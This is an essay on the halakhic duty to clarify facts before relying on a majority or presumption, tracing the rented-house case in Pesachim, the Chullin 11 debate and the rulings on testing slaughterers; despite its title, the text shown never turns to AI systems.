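# The duty to check before relying on a presumption, in Jewish law and in AI systems

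## Doubt, majority and presumption in Jewish law

Jewish law (halakha) requires a household to search its home for leaven (bread and other fermented grain) on the night before Passover. Suppose a tenant takes over a house the next morning and does not know whether the owner searched it. Most owners do search, and this one lives a street away. May the tenant rely on what owners usually do, or must the tenant ask?

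The example of the house comes from the Talmud, on the page that Hadran's *Pesachim 4* translates and explains, but the question applies to much more than leaven. Under halakha, people may settle an unknown fact by a majority (*rov*), meaning what is usually so, or by a presumption (*chazaka*), meaning roughly what was so before or how people normally behave. In *Is Clarification Necessary in the Presence of a Rov or Chazaka?*, the Israeli rabbi Yechezkel Yakovson asks whether someone who could find out the truth has to do so before relying on either. Many authorities say yes, at least in some cases. This is the duty to check, and the condition for it is called *efshar levarer*, "it is possible to clarify". Other authorities think the majority or the presumption is enough by itself.

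### The layers of authority

The word halakha comes from the Hebrew for walking, or a path. My Jewish Learning's *Introduction to Halacha, the Jewish Legal Tradition* explains that the Hebrew Bible often gives its laws in very general terms, and that halakha is the system of interpretation rabbis built on them. In the late second century, Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi and his colleagues began to organise the oral tradition. Their work, the Mishnah, is arranged by topic, but the legal scholars Broyde and Pill describe it as closer to a digest than to a code. It preserves conflicting opinions and usually only implies which one to follow.

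Rabbis in Palestine and Persia then spent centuries analyzing the Mishnah, and the Talmud is the record of their discussions. There are two Talmuds, of which the Babylonian is the more authoritative. Gabbay and Koppel (2011), in *Uncertainty Rules in Talmudic Reasoning*, date its compilation to between the second and seventh centuries and call it the primary source for all later Jewish law. It contains arguments, some real and some imagined, about a wide range of particular cases, and often leaves the principle behind a ruling unstated. Readers therefore have to work out from cases about houses, knives and animals whether there is a general duty to check.

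The medieval authorities, the *Rishonim* ("first ones"), did much of that work. Rashi (1040–1105), in France, wrote the commentary that students of the Talmud still read first. The Tosafot are glosses by scholars of the next few generations, starting with Rashi's grandson, and many of them address contradictions between Talmudic passages. Maimonides instead wrote a complete code, the *Mishneh Torah*, which Sefaria's *An Extremely Short and Oversimplified Timeline of Jewish History and Halacha* dates to 1180.

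The same timeline dates Joseph Karo's code, the *Shulchan Aruch*, to 1563. Karo was the leading authority for Sephardic Jews, those of Spanish and North African tradition. Moses Isserles of Poland, known as the Rema, added glosses that mark where the practice of Ashkenazi Jews (Germany and Eastern Europe) differs. Publishers always print the two together, according to My Jewish Learning, so the ruling and the dissent appear on the same page. The authorities since then are the *Acharonim* ("later ones"). They write commentaries on the code, such as the *Mishnah Berurah* of the late 1800s, and responsa, which are written answers to real questions. Later authorities do not normally overrule the Talmud. They argue about what it meant, so an eleventh-century reading of one line can still matter to a ruling today.

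### Doubt

A doubt (*safek*) is uncertainty about a fact on which a legal ruling depends. Writers define its scope differently. Aiken (2024), in the short practical guide *Halachic Decisions (Psak)*, uses the word only for situations that are impossible to determine. Taken literally, that would mean the tenant whose landlord is a street away is uninformed rather than in doubt.

Koppel (2003), in *Resolving Uncertainty*, defines doubt more technically, as a case with two possibilities to which no rule of majority applies. Koppel's example is a piece of meat found in the street that might have come from either of two shops, one kosher and one not.

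On this account, a case can be in doubt even when one answer is more likely than the other. Jews may not make use of an idol unless its owner has renounced it, and the owner of a broken idol probably has. In a Talmudic dispute, Rabbi Yochanan nevertheless prohibited the use of a broken idol. Koppel, following the contemporary rabbi Osher Weiss, explains that "probably" here is only an observer's impression. It is not based on a recognised class of cases, so it does not legally count as a majority.

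Jewish law generally decides doubts about biblical law strictly and doubts about laws the rabbis added leniently. A Talmudic discussion, translated in full on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, applies both parts of this rule to an egg that may have been laid on a festival. Jews may not use an egg laid on a festival until the festival is over. Rabba held that this ban is biblical, so an egg laid on an unknown day is forbidden too. Rav Yosef and Rabbi Yitzchak held that the ban is a rabbinic decree, and on their view the uncertain egg ought to be permitted. Schwartz (2009), in *Babylonian Talmud, Betza 3a*, explains the rule in religious terms, saying that people may take a chance with a human rule, even a sage's, but not with God's.

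Rabbi Michael Abraham describes a disagreement among medieval authorities about where this strictness comes from. Maimonides held that biblical law allows leniency even when the doubt concerns a biblical law, and that the rabbis added the requirement to be strict. Rashba, a leading Spanish authority, held that the requirement is biblical too.

The lenient half of the rule about doubts does not reliably excuse the tenant from searching. The search is a rabbinic addition, since under biblical law it is enough to renounce any leaven in the house, but the rabbis often decide doubts about leaven strictly, as *Talmudic Methodology*, a lecture from the Israeli academy Yeshivat Har Etzion, points out. The first mishnah on the subject requires a search anywhere that leaven might be. If anything excuses the tenant from searching, it is what owners usually do.

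### Majority

When a thing could belong to either a larger or a smaller group and nobody knows which, the law assigns it to the larger. Rabbi J. David Bleich explains the idea of a majority this way in an extract in the Shalom Hartman Institute's *Strategies for Navigating Uncertainty*, a collection of translated sources. The rabbis of the Talmud distinguished a majority that is "in front of us" (countable) from one that is not (uncountable).

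The standard example of a countable majority is a town with ten butcher shops, nine of them kosher. A piece of meat found in the street counts as kosher because nine of its ten possible sources are kosher. Abraham stresses that this majority is local. It comes from having the full list of shops in this town, not from a law of nature that makes most shops kosher.

The usual example of an uncountable majority is the health of animals. A *tereifa* is an animal with a fatal defect, and Jews may not eat its meat even if it was slaughtered correctly. Most animals have no such defect, so in Sefaria's text of the Talmud, rabbi after rabbi assumes that an unexamined animal is sound. The claim about most animals rests on experience with some of them rather than a count of all of them. Gabbay and Koppel give the everyday example of milk, which people drink because most cows are healthy, even though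 a cow's illness may be undetectable until someone cuts the cow open.

Koppel compares the two kinds of majority to two ways of understanding probability. The butcher shops, a countable majority, resemble a dice game, where the possible outcomes are known and one only has to count them. The healthy cow, an uncountable majority, resembles life insurance. An insurer has no list of equally likely futures for a healthy man of forty, only a record of how long similar men have lived, and has to decide who counts as similar. The Talmud relies on an uncountable majority to presume that a child will grow up fertile. The evidence for that could come from all young mammals, all human children, or only children with the same medical history. A class that is too broad may be irrelevant to this child, and one that is too narrow provides too little evidence. Koppel concludes that anyone can apply a countable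 majority on the spot, but people need rabbinic approval before using an uncountable one.

Gabbay and Koppel argue that these principles are a set of rules for action, not an early theory of probability. A variation on the butcher shop case shows why. If a customer buys meat from one of the ten shops and then forgets which, the odds that it is kosher are still nine in ten, yet the rabbis prohibit it. According to Koppel, the meat found in the street had left the shops before anyone asked about it, so it needs a status of its own. The customer's meat was still part of a mixed set of shops when it was bought, so it takes on the mixed status of the set. Koppel admits that putting the purchase in that category is somewhat counterintuitive.

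If someone accidentally mixes kosher and non-kosher milk, the mixture is kosher only if it contains more than sixty times as much kosher milk as non-kosher. If 5% of cows had a hidden illness that made their milk non-kosher, the pooled milk of a huge herd would be about one part in twenty non-kosher, roughly three times the limit. Most commentators permit it anyway, because the majority rule has already classed each cow as healthy, so the law treats all the milk as kosher. A rule like this doesn't account for how risk adds up across cases, and it gives people no reason to check again later.

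### Presumption

*Chazaka* has many senses. Abraham mentions that the standard Talmudic encyclopedia gives it fifteen long entries. Two of the senses are relevant to the duty to check.

One presumption is that a thing keeps its last known status. A ritual bath (*mikveh*) purifies people only if it holds a minimum volume of water. Once someone has checked the volume, people go on relying on the bath, even if they later doubt whether it still holds enough. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *How Does Chazaka Operate?* explains that, by the usual view, the presumption permits people to act as if the water were still there but does not prove that it is.

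A last known status can also count against a person. Hadran's *Chullin 10* discusses a slaughterer who finds a notch in the knife afterwards. The notch would invalidate the slaughter only if it was there during the cut. Rav Huna worried that the animal's hide had caused it, so he relied on the animal's last known status. A living animal is forbidden as food, and it stays forbidden until the slaughter is known to have been proper. Rav Chisda was willing to attribute the notch to a bone that the knife struck after the slaughter. The Talmud concludes by following Rav Chisda if the slaughterer broke bones with the knife, and Rav Huna if he did not.

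Scholars still argue about whether a presumption carries over the facts or only the ruling. Yeshivat Har Etzion finds this dispute in a case of doubtful slaughter. Everyone agrees that nobody may eat the animal, but there is disagreement about whether its carcass also makes people ritually impure, as the carcass of a badly slaughtered animal would. According to an anonymous early teaching, it does, which fits the idea that the law treats the slaughter as having actually failed. Rabbi Elazar son of Rabbi Yannai says it does not. While the animal was alive, it was forbidden as food but not impure, and on this reading the presumption carries over only what was already the case.

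The other sense of chazaka is the presumption that people behaved as they normally do. Yakovson gives the example that borrowers do not repay loans before they are due. The Talmud gives another on the same page as the case of the rented house. When a man known to be scrupulous about tithes dies and leaves a storehouse full of produce, his heirs may treat all of it as tithed, even if it had been there only a day.

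The tenant needs a presumption of this behavioural kind, namely that owners search their houses on the night they are supposed to. The house's last known status doesn't help, because the house presumably had bread in it all year. The presumption about owners looks a lot like an uncountable majority, and Yakovson explains such norms by what "the majority of people" do, so the two terms are hard to separate here. Last known status is easier to distinguish from a majority. In a passage that the Shalom Hartman Institute translates, Rabbi Elchonon Wasserman, a later authority, writes that an uncountable majority clarifies a doubt, while keeping to the status quo leaves the doubt unresolved.

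### At the outset and after the fact

Halakha often gives two answers to one question, depending on when someone asks it. *Lechatchila*, "at the outset", is what a person should do when planning. *Bediavad*, "after the fact", is what the law will accept once the thing is done, or once nothing better is possible. According to Practical Halacha's *Accidental or Intentional*, nobody may deliberately choose the after-the-fact standard while the better one is still available. A blog on the writing of Torah scrolls, *Bidi’eved, Lechatchila, & Mehudar* (2011), warns readers against taking "after the fact" to mean "good enough"; it is closer to making do with the best anyone can hope for.

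The lenient rule for rabbinic doubts has the same condition. According to Halacha2Go's *But it’s only a D’Rabbanan, anyway!*, people may not enter such a doubt on purpose and then claim the leniency, which is meant for those already in doubt.

A check can be a duty at the outset without being essential after the fact. Rashi wrote that people do not examine a slaughtered animal for all eighteen fatal defects, because they rely on the majority of animals being sound. They do examine the lung, where problems are frequent enough to be what later authorities call a common minority. But if someone removed the lung and it went unexamined, Rashi still allowed the meat on the basis of the majority, though his teacher disagreed.

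A tenant already has to make do if the landlord has gone abroad, but not if the landlord lives a street away.

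## The Talmudic sources of the duty to check

The duty to check has two sources in the Talmud. One is the discussion of the rented house in Pesachim, the volume on Passover. The other is in Chullin, the volume on slaughter and meat, where the rabbis ask why anyone may rely on an uncountable majority. In both passages, checking comes up in the middle of an argument about something else, which left later authorities a lot of room to disagree about it.

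### The house rented on the fourteenth

Passover begins when the fourteenth day of the month of Nisan ends. Jewish days start at nightfall, so the night of the search is part of the fourteenth. In Sefaria's text of the passage, Rav Nachman bar Yitzchak, a Babylonian rabbi, is asked two questions about a house rented out on the fourteenth.

The first question is who has to search the house. The leaven is the landlord's, but the tenant will be living there over Passover. Rav Nachman bar Yitzchak answers with a *baraita*, a teaching from the time of the Mishnah that its editors left out. The landlord has to search if the fourteenth began before he handed over the keys, and otherwise the tenant does. So if a tenant gets the keys on the morning of the fourteenth, the landlord was supposed to search the house the night before.

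The other question is whether such a house counts as searched. An unnamed objector asks why this matters, since the tenant could ask the landlord ("Let him ask him," in Aramaic *lishayleih*). The reply is that the landlord is not there to ask, and the rabbis want to know whether to put the tenant to the trouble of searching.

The objector in this exchange seems to assume that a tenant has to ask the landlord before relying on a presumption, and no one argues for this rule. The respondent accepts it by answering that the landlord is unavailable. The debate then turns to the absent landlord and doesn't return to the case where he is at home.

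To settle whether the house counts as searched, Rav Nachman bar Yitzchak cites another baraita, which accepts anyone's word that leaven has been removed, even that of a woman, a slave or a minor. Rabbinic courts did not normally accept testimony from any of these people. Perhaps, then, the house already counts as searched without their word. Rashi, in a comment that Abraham quotes, explains the underlying assumption that even a man whom the rabbis would not trust on other religious matters is reliable about the search, because everyone is prompt about it.

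The argument continues on the following page in Sefaria. If all houses count as searched on the fourteenth, the baraita should have been a ruling about houses, with no mention of women, slaves and minors. So maybe their word does matter. But then a house that nobody vouches for does not count as searched, which would settle the question against the tenant. The rabbis reject this too. The baraita could be about a house whose owner is known not to have searched it, where a woman, a slave or a child says "we searched it". The rabbis accept that claim because the search is only a rabbinic requirement. On this reading, the baraita has no bearing on ordinary houses.

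The attempted proof doesn't settle the question either way, leaving only the remark that one could still hold that the house counts as searched. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Pesachim*, a study guide, treats this as the Talmud's conclusion, and adds that a tenant who can ask the owner directly should not rely on it. The end of the passage doesn't support this addition, which comes from the objection at the start and the Tosafot's reading of the argument in between.

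### Tosafot, the Ri and the Bach

At one point in this argument, the rabbis suppose that people accept a child's word because the house already counts as searched. The Tosafot scholars found this odd, because if the house already counts as searched, no one should need the child's word. Dafyomi.co.il prints their comment in Hebrew and English.

The Ri (Rabbi Isaac, a great-grandson of Rashi) offered two answers. One is that the owner is in town, so the tenant must still go and ask him, even though the house counts as searched. If a woman, a slave or a child reports that the search took place, the tenant need not go. Here the Ri finally states the duty to check outright, since a tenant may rely on the presumption only if he cannot ask.

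The check is not very demanding. On the Ri's answer, the word of one of these witnesses is enough without asking the owner, even though their reliability was in doubt. In another comment on the page, Tosafot discuss why the rabbis might have distrusted them about leaven in particular. People relied on women and slaves every day to slaughter animals and remove forbidden fat, which are matters of biblical law. But searching a house takes more effort and care, and Tosafot cite an explanation in the Jerusalem Talmud, the less authoritative of the two Talmuds, that women are lazy.

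The Ri also had to explain why nobody needs to ask a scrupulous man whether he has tithed his produce, even when he is available to answer. The Ri explains that such a man is sending food for someone else to eat, so he has presumably made sure that he isn't leading that person into sin. An unsearched house would be a less serious pitfall, so the tenant has to ask. Here the duty to check surprisingly gets weaker as the stakes rise, because higher stakes give the other person more reason to have been careful, which strengthens the presumption about him.

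The stakes with a house are fairly low, at least if the tenant discovers the problem in time. The Talmud goes on to discuss a tenant who rents a house on the understanding that it has been searched and then finds that it hasn't. Abaye, another Babylonian rabbi, holds that the tenant cannot cancel the lease, because people are glad to carry out a commandment themselves, or even pay someone else to do it.

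The Ri's other answer does not rely on a duty to ask. Suppose the woman, slave or child admits that the owner never searched, but adds, "we did". The tenant can believe them because of an argument called *migo*: if they had wanted to mislead the tenant, they could have kept quiet, and the tenant would have relied on the presumption. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to ask an owner who is in town. If the tenant would have responded to their silence by asking the owner, who would have admitted that there was no search, then keeping quiet was not a safe way to deceive the tenant. The *migo* answer therefore works best if the owner is away or if there is no duty to ask.

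The chief medieval source for the duty on this page is therefore one of two explanations by the same scholar, both of which explain a stage of the argument that the rabbis later abandon. Yakovson nevertheless holds that the duty survives into the Talmud's conclusion, and reports that most commentators side with the Ri. Among them are the Ran (Rabbi Nissim of Gerona, in fourteenth-century Spain), who extended the duty to the questioning of slaughterers, and Joseph Karo in the *Beit Yosef*, the commentary he wrote before his code. Yakovson's position is reasonable, because the rabbis replace the abandoned proof with a different case and never deny that a tenant would have to ask an owner who was around, though they never confirm it either.

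The Bach (Rabbi Joel Sirkis, in seventeenth-century Poland) disagreed. As Yakovson reports the argument, the objection "let him ask him" was raised before anyone knew of the presumption, when the tenant had nothing to rely on and so had to ask. Once the rabbis concluded that houses count as searched on the fourteenth, the objection no longer applied, and a tenant does not have to ask even if the landlord is next door.

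The Bach is right about the order of events, but the exchange makes more sense on the Ri's reading. The objector complains that it makes no difference whether the house counts as searched. If a presumption excused the tenant from asking, the obvious reply would be that it decides whether he has to ask. Instead, the reply is that the landlord is away. Both speakers seem to assume that the tenant should ask the landlord if he is available, whether or not the house counts as searched.

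The Bach could answer that "let him ask him" is only common sense. There is little point in debating what the landlord probably did when he is nearby and can be asked, and one can think that without believing the tenant has a legal duty to find him. The Bach's position also requires the presumption to be firmly established by the end of the passage, but the closing lines only defend it as possible.

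Even if the Ri is right, the passage supports a narrower duty than the phrase "where it is possible to clarify" suggests. A tenant whose landlord is away can still find out whether there is leaven in the house by searching it, but doesn't have to if the house counts as searched. The objector expected the tenant only to ask the landlord, which takes much less effort than a search.

### Ten attempts to justify a majority

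The discussion in Chullin starts from the rule of following the majority. In Hadran's *Chullin 11*, which gives the whole page in Aramaic and English, the rabbis ask where the rule comes from and are surprised that anyone needs to ask, since Exodus 23:2 speaks of inclining after the majority. They agree that the verse covers majorities that can be counted, such as a majority of butcher shops or of judges' votes on a court, but they want a source for majorities that cannot be counted.

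One example is a boy and a girl in a levirate marriage, in which the brother of a man who died childless marries the widow. The purpose of such a marriage is to have children, so it would be forbidden if either of them turned out to be infertile. Nobody can know that while they are still children, but they may stay together because most children mature normally.

Ten rabbis then each cite a biblical law that they think makes sense only if people may rely on an uncountable majority. Most of the examples involve a *tereifa*. The term also covers a person with a fatal condition, and killing such a person is not a capital crime.

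| Rabbi | Biblical law | What might be wrong | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar | The priest does not cut up the head of a burnt offering | The membrane of the brain may have a hole | The priest could split the head without severing it, and look |
| Mar son of Ravina | Nobody may break a bone of the Passover lamb | The same | A hot coal could burn through the skull |
| Nachman bar Yitzchak | The priest offers a lamb's fat tail whole | The spinal cord may be severed | The priest could open the tail and leave the halves joined |
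| Sheshet son of Idi | Elders break a heifer's neck after an unsolved killing | The heifer may be a tereifa | Nobody eats it, so that may not matter. Answer: it atones, like a sacrifice |
| Rabba bar Sheila | The priests burn the red heifer whole | The same | The same. Answer: the Bible calls it a purification offering |
| Acha bar Yaakov | The two goats of the Day of Atonement must be alike | The goat thrown off the cliff may be a tereifa | Someone could examine it afterwards. Answer: it breaks apart before it is halfway down |
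| Mari | Anyone who strikes his father dies | The man may not be his father | The parents may have been in prison together. Answer: even that is not certain |
| Kahana | A murderer dies | The victim may have been a tereifa | A court could examine the body. Answer: the sword may have gone in through an older wound |
| Ravina | False witnesses in a capital case die | The person they accused may be a tereifa | A court could examine the body. Answer: the penalty applies only if the accused is still alive |
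| Ashi | People may slaughter an animal and eat it | The knife may have cut through an existing hole | Perhaps this holds only where nobody can check |

The first three proposals fail because someone could check. If the priest can open the head and inspect the membrane, the law about the head doesn't show that he relied on most animals being healthy. In the next six, the rabbis answer this objection. Aviram points out in *Majority Rules* that in each of these cases there is an obstacle to examining the particular animal or person.

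A rabbi who wants to show that a law relies on a majority has to rule out the possibility that somebody simply checked. The most convincing examples are therefore ones where checking is impossible, like the goat at the bottom of the cliff. But such examples do not establish what to do when checking is easy.

Rav Ashi's proposal uses the most ordinary case of the ten. The Bible permits people to slaughter an animal and eat it, although the knife may cut through an existing hole and destroy the evidence of it. In Sefaria's text, Rav Ashi recalls presenting the idea to Rav Kahana, though others remembered Rav Kahana presenting it to Rav Shimi. The listener objected that "perhaps where it is possible, it is possible", meaning that perhaps people must check when they can and may go without checking only when they can't. This objection applies to the other proposals as well.

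### What "possible" means

The objection is even more compressed in Aramaic: *heicha de-efshar, efshar; heicha de-lo efshar, lo efshar*. The vocalised text at AlHaTorah has no word for examining. Sefaria's English has "where it is possible to examine the situation" and adds that people do not follow the majority in such a case. Zahavy (2011), in *Talmud Bavli Hullin 12a-b translation of Tzvee Zahavy*, puts "to examine the animal" in square brackets, which shows that the translator supplied the phrase.

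Translators have to add something to the line, and they don't all add the same thing. My Jewish Learning's *Chullin 11* (2026) explains it as meaning that people count shops or judges when they can, and otherwise rely on what they know about the world. If that is right, the passage doesn't mention a duty to check.

This reading doesn't fit the argument, though it is attractive. The rabbis had set countable majorities aside before the first proposal. The line begins with "perhaps" and is an objection to Rav Ashi, but a rule about when to count would not challenge him. The earlier objections were also about looking inside a head or a tail, so an objection about examining the animal follows naturally.

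Fuchs (2014), in *Must We Check For Treifos?*, offers a third reading, which distinguishes between relying on a majority when it is necessary and when it isn't. In most cases this gives the same result as asking whether a person can check, since nobody needs to rely on a majority if they can look. The results differ when a person can't check but could do without the meat. For example, nobody can find a hole that the knife has destroyed, but most people could eat vegetables instead. On Fuchs's reading, the biblical laws might not support relying on a majority even in that case.

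### Rabbi Meir and the Passover lamb

The rabbis support the objection with the case of Rabbi Meir, a leading sage of the second century. Most of his colleagues followed the majority, but Rabbi Meir was "concerned for the minority": he took account of the less common possibility even against an uncountable majority.

How, then, could Rabbi Meir eat meat, when any animal might have had a hole where the knife went in? The Bible commands people to eat the Passover lamb and the meat of certain other sacrifices, so he must have eaten meat at least then. The rabbis argue that the only explanation is that he relied on the majority only when he had to, because he couldn't check.

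The rabbis then apply the same distinction to Rabbi Meir's opponents. If Rabbi Meir could accept all the biblical laws in the discussion and still refuse to follow a majority where checking was possible, those laws don't prove that anyone may follow a majority in such cases. Perhaps the other sages, too, had biblical support only for cases where nobody can check.

Rabbi Meir may also have made an exception for very small risks. *Probability in the Talmud* (Rabinovitch, 1969) collects cases in which he set aside his concern for the minority. In one kind of case, the majority is overwhelming. Rabbi Meir accepted that court scribes know the law, since an ignorant one must be very rare. In another, the risk comes from a minority of a minority. People make cheese with rennet from the stomachs of calves, and rennet from a calf slaughtered for an idol would be a problem. Rabbi Meir did not worry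 about this because most calves are not slaughtered for idols, and calves are themselves a minority of cattle.

A hole exactly where the knife goes in seems about as remote. If Rabbi Meir dismissed it for that reason, he could have eaten meat without distinguishing between what he could check and what he couldn't. The rabbis in Chullin do not consider this, but their objection would still hold because it doesn't depend on what Rabbi Meir thought. It requires only that someone could consistently follow majorities only as a last resort, and the ten biblical laws would look the same if everyone did.

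They would also look the same if everyone followed majorities all the time. The objection therefore removes a proof that people may rely on an uncountable majority without checking, but it does not prove that they must check first. It is phrased with "perhaps" and never becomes a ruling. Hadran's summary of the page accordingly says only that one "may be required" to investigate where it is possible to determine the facts.

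The case of the rented house does not make up for this either. The objector there was discussing a presumption that people do what they are supposed to do, as it applied to a rabbinic rule, and checking meant asking a neighbour. The discussion in Chullin is about biblical law, and checking often means cutting something open. Anyone who wants a general duty to check has to argue that these are versions of the same case.

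### Rashi's way out

If none of the ten proposals works, the permission to rely on an uncountable majority when people could check needs another basis. According to Fuchs, Rashi accepted that the Talmud had found no source for this permission and held that the law grants it anyway. Rashi suggested that it could be a law Moses received orally at Sinai, not derived from a verse, or that it could follow from the rule about countable majorities, with the uncountable kind as a branch of it.

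The suggestion about countable majorities is hard to accept. If the rabbis could have derived one kind of majority from the other, ten of them would not have searched the laws of sacrifice and murder for a separate source. Fuchs raises this problem and a second one, which Rabbi Akiva Eiger, a later authority, noted in the margin of the Talmud. Later in Chullin, Rashi names as the source two of the earlier proposals that the rabbis had not disproved, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no source was left.

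An oral law from Sinai would explain why ten rabbis could not find a verse that settled the matter, but it conflicts with the later comment just as much. It also can't be tested, because there is no text whose wording could show whether the law covers people who are able to check. Rashi thought that it did, and common practice, which checks only the lungs, supported his view. *Rashi's secret TB Khullin11-12* (Greene, 2026) quotes the end of Rashi's comment: "Nevertheless, we don't publicize this."

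For Rashi, the lung inspection needs a specific reason, which is that defects are more common in the lungs. Under a general duty to check, people would have to examine the lungs simply because they can, and the practice of not checking the rest of the animal would need a reason instead.

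## The slaughterer who can be questioned: is the duty general?

Someone who buys meat from an unfamiliar slaughterer is in much the same position as the tenant. Slaughterers usually know their job, just as landlords usually search their houses, and in both cases the person who knows the answer may be close enough to ask. But the meat is a more serious matter, because biblical law forbids meat from a badly slaughtered animal, while the search for leaven is a rabbinic rule. If the duty to check covers slaughterers too, it is probably not peculiar to Passover.

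Slaughter is also easy to get wrong. The slaughterer has to cut most of the windpipe and gullet with a perfectly smooth knife, without pausing, pressing down or hiding the blade under either of them. A customer who looks at the carcass is unlikely to notice that the slaughterer paused, so the practical check is to test the slaughterer's knowledge.

### Unknown slaughterers in the Talmud

The rabbis take up this subject in Chullin 12a, right after debating what to do "where it is possible". In Sefaria's text, they quote a baraita about someone who finds a slaughtered chicken in the market, or who sends an agent to slaughter a chicken and later finds it dead. In both cases the chicken counts as properly slaughtered, because most people who engage in slaughter are experts.

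Rav Nachman, another Babylonian rabbi, did not base the agent case on a presumption that agents do what they are told. Even if the agent forgot and a stranger who overheard the request killed the chicken instead, the stranger was probably competent too. But it would matter who acted if the owner had sent the agent to set aside the priests' share of a crop, because a stranger cannot validly do that without the owner's knowledge.

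Evidence about a particular animal can override the majority. A man loses his young goats and roosters and finds them slaughtered. He may eat them if they are in a house, but not if they are on a scrap heap in the market, because whoever slaughtered them may have thrown them away after a botched cut. According to Rav Nachman bar Yitzchak, the sages who debated this case disagreed only about a scrap heap inside a house.

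In these cases there is nobody to question, except perhaps the agent, and the rabbis do not discuss whether the owner should go and find him.

The slaughterer who might be present comes up earlier, on page 3. The first mishnah in Chullin permits everyone to slaughter, but then adds that the slaughter is valid if others are watching, which sounds more restrictive. Sefaria's text gives several attempts to reconcile the two statements. Ravina's is that people may slaughter at the outset only if others know that they know the laws. If a stranger slaughters anyway, someone has to examine him, and the meat is permitted only if he passes. The remark about people watching applies when the stranger is "not before us" and cannot be examined, in which case his meat is forbidden unless someone saw him slaughter.

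Ravina's colleagues disagreed, arguing that most people who engage in slaughter are experts. Their argument rules out Ravina's ban on unknown slaughterers, and the case of the chicken in the market shows that people may eat an absent slaughterer's meat. But Ravina's colleagues did not say whether anyone must examine a stranger who has just slaughtered an animal and is still there.

### The Rif and the Ran

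Rashi thought that nobody had to test the slaughterer. Rabbi Shuki Meirson, in a short Hebrew article about this majority, quotes Rashi's conclusion that "therefore he does not need to be tested". Meirson adds that, on the straightforward reading, Rashi relied on the majority even before the cut, since anyone who comes forward to slaughter presumably knows how.

The opposing view comes from the Rif (Isaac Alfasi, 1013–1103), who compiled the Talmud's legal decisions into a digest in North Africa. According to Taragin's *Resolving a Safek that can be Further Clarified*, the Rif let people rely on the majority only if the slaughterer can't be questioned. If they know who he is and he is local, they must question him.

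Meirson traces the disagreement to two uses of the majority. On page 12, the majority serves to settle doubts. A man who finds a chicken in the market cares about the slaughterer's expertise only because he needs to know whether he can eat the chicken. On this view, he should not need the majority if he can settle the doubt by asking. On page 3, the majority describes how the world is. Slaughterers are experts, so there is no doubt to settle and no reason to test anyone. The Rif followed the first approach and Rashi the second.

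The Rif doesn't fit this account perfectly. As in the case of the notched knife, an animal counts as forbidden until people know that someone slaughtered it properly. The Rif had to explain how a majority could satisfy that requirement, and he answered that since most slaughterers are experts, it is as if people did know. That sounds a lot like the approach Meirson attributes to Rashi. If the majority is as good as knowledge, there must be another reason for testing a slaughterer.

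The obvious argument for a duty to question the slaughterer comes from the rented house, which Taragin cites in support of the Rif. Yakovson reports that the Ran took the Ri's rule about asking the landlord and applied it to other areas of law, including slaughter. The argument is attractive because if a tenant has to ask the landlord about a rabbinic requirement, it's hard to see why a customer could ignore the slaughterer when biblical law is at stake. Questioning the slaughterer is also not much more trouble than going to ask the landlord.

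Still, this is a general rule drawn mostly from one case, and it would fail if there were something special about leaven.

### The Ba'al HaMaor and the Ritva

The Ba'al HaMaor and the Ritva did not require people to question slaughterers. The Ba'al HaMaor (Rabbi Zerachiah ha-Levi) was a twelfth-century critic of the Rif, and the Ritva (Rabbi Yom Tov ben Avraham Isbilli) wrote a concise Talmud commentary in Spain around the start of the fourteenth century. The Ramban, who defended the Rif against the Ba'al HaMaor, argued that incompetent slaughterers were not rare enough to ignore.

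Anyone who takes the Ritva's side has to either explain why the tenant must ask the landlord or deny that he must. The Bach later denied it. The Ritva accepted that the tenant must ask, but wrote that not all presumptions are the same. On this view, the Ran is right about the rented house, but the case has no bearing on slaughterers.

Yakovson's reason for the distinction is that the whole purpose of the search for leaven is to remove doubt. People who check vegetables for insects do not recite a blessing, because they only want insect-free vegetables. People who search for leaven do recite one, and it is not wasted if they find nothing. The search itself matters, so a presumption that there is nothing to find is not a good substitute for it.

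Yakovson also cites a case in which a mouse carries one of ten piles, nine of matza (unleavened bread) and one of leaven, into a house that the owner has already searched. Nobody knows which pile it took. Maimonides required the owner to search again. His critic the Ra'avad objected that the search is only a rabbinic duty, so the doubt should be decided leniently. The Ra'ah, a later Spanish authority, defended Maimonides by arguing that the search exists to resolve doubts, so a new doubt calls for a new search.

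The case of the mouse is weaker evidence than it looks. The mouse took its pile from a fixed set, as in the case of the customer who forgot which butcher's shop he had used, so the law treats the odds as even although they were nine to one. The Ra'avad's objection also assumes that this is a case of doubt. The ruling therefore shows that people cannot use the lenient rule for rabbinic doubts to avoid a search, but not that they can't use a majority or a presumption to do so.

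Yakovson's explanation also seems to imply too much. If people must remove every doubt about leaven, a tenant whose landlord is abroad should have to search the house, but the Talmud leaves open the possibility that he doesn't. One could reply that the landlord has probably already searched, and the tenant only needs to confirm it. But then asking the landlord looks like an ordinary precaution, and there is no obvious reason to take it with landlords but not with slaughterers.

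The Ritva may have meant only that slaughterers are more reliable than landlords. If so, his disagreement with the Ran would be partly about how much people can trust slaughterers, and the answer could differ from town to town.

### The ruling in the Shulchan Aruch

Joseph Karo sided with the Rif in the first paragraph of *Yoreh De'ah*, the part of the *Shulchan Aruch* that includes the food laws. In the Hebrew text printed in Sefaria's *Laws of Kosher Slaughter*, Karo permits people to let anyone slaughter for them at the outset, even someone whose competence is unknown, because most people who regularly slaughter are competent. This applies only when the slaughterer is "not before us". If he is present, people must test whether he knows the laws.

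This looks contradictory, because people may give an animal to an unknown slaughterer at the outset but must test any slaughterer who is present. The Rosh (Rabbi Asher ben Yechiel, who moved from Germany to Spain in the early fourteenth century) had already explained that the test can come after the slaughter. He was not worried that people might forget the test and eat the meat, because most slaughterers are competent and the meat would still not be forbidden. The same is true if the slaughterer leaves before anyone can test him.

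For the Rosh, then, people have a duty to test the slaughterer, but the meat can be kosher without the test. While he is present, people may not eat until they have tested him. Once he leaves, they may eat without testing him, which is odd because nothing about the meat has changed. They are presumably not allowed to wait for him to leave, since nobody may deliberately choose the after-the-fact standard.

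In his gloss, the Rema adds a second view, that people should not rely on the presumption before the slaughter if they can find out the truth, so they have to test the slaughterer first. Once he has slaughtered the animal, they may rely on the presumption without testing him, even if he is still there. This view is therefore stricter than Karo's before the slaughter and more lenient afterwards.

| View | Before the slaughter | Afterwards, if he is still there | Afterwards, if he has left |
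|---|---|---|---|
| Ravina | Test him | Test him | Forbidden unless someone watched |
| Karo, in line with the Rif | He may slaughter untested | Test him | Permitted |
| Second view in the Rema's gloss | Test him | No test needed | Permitted |
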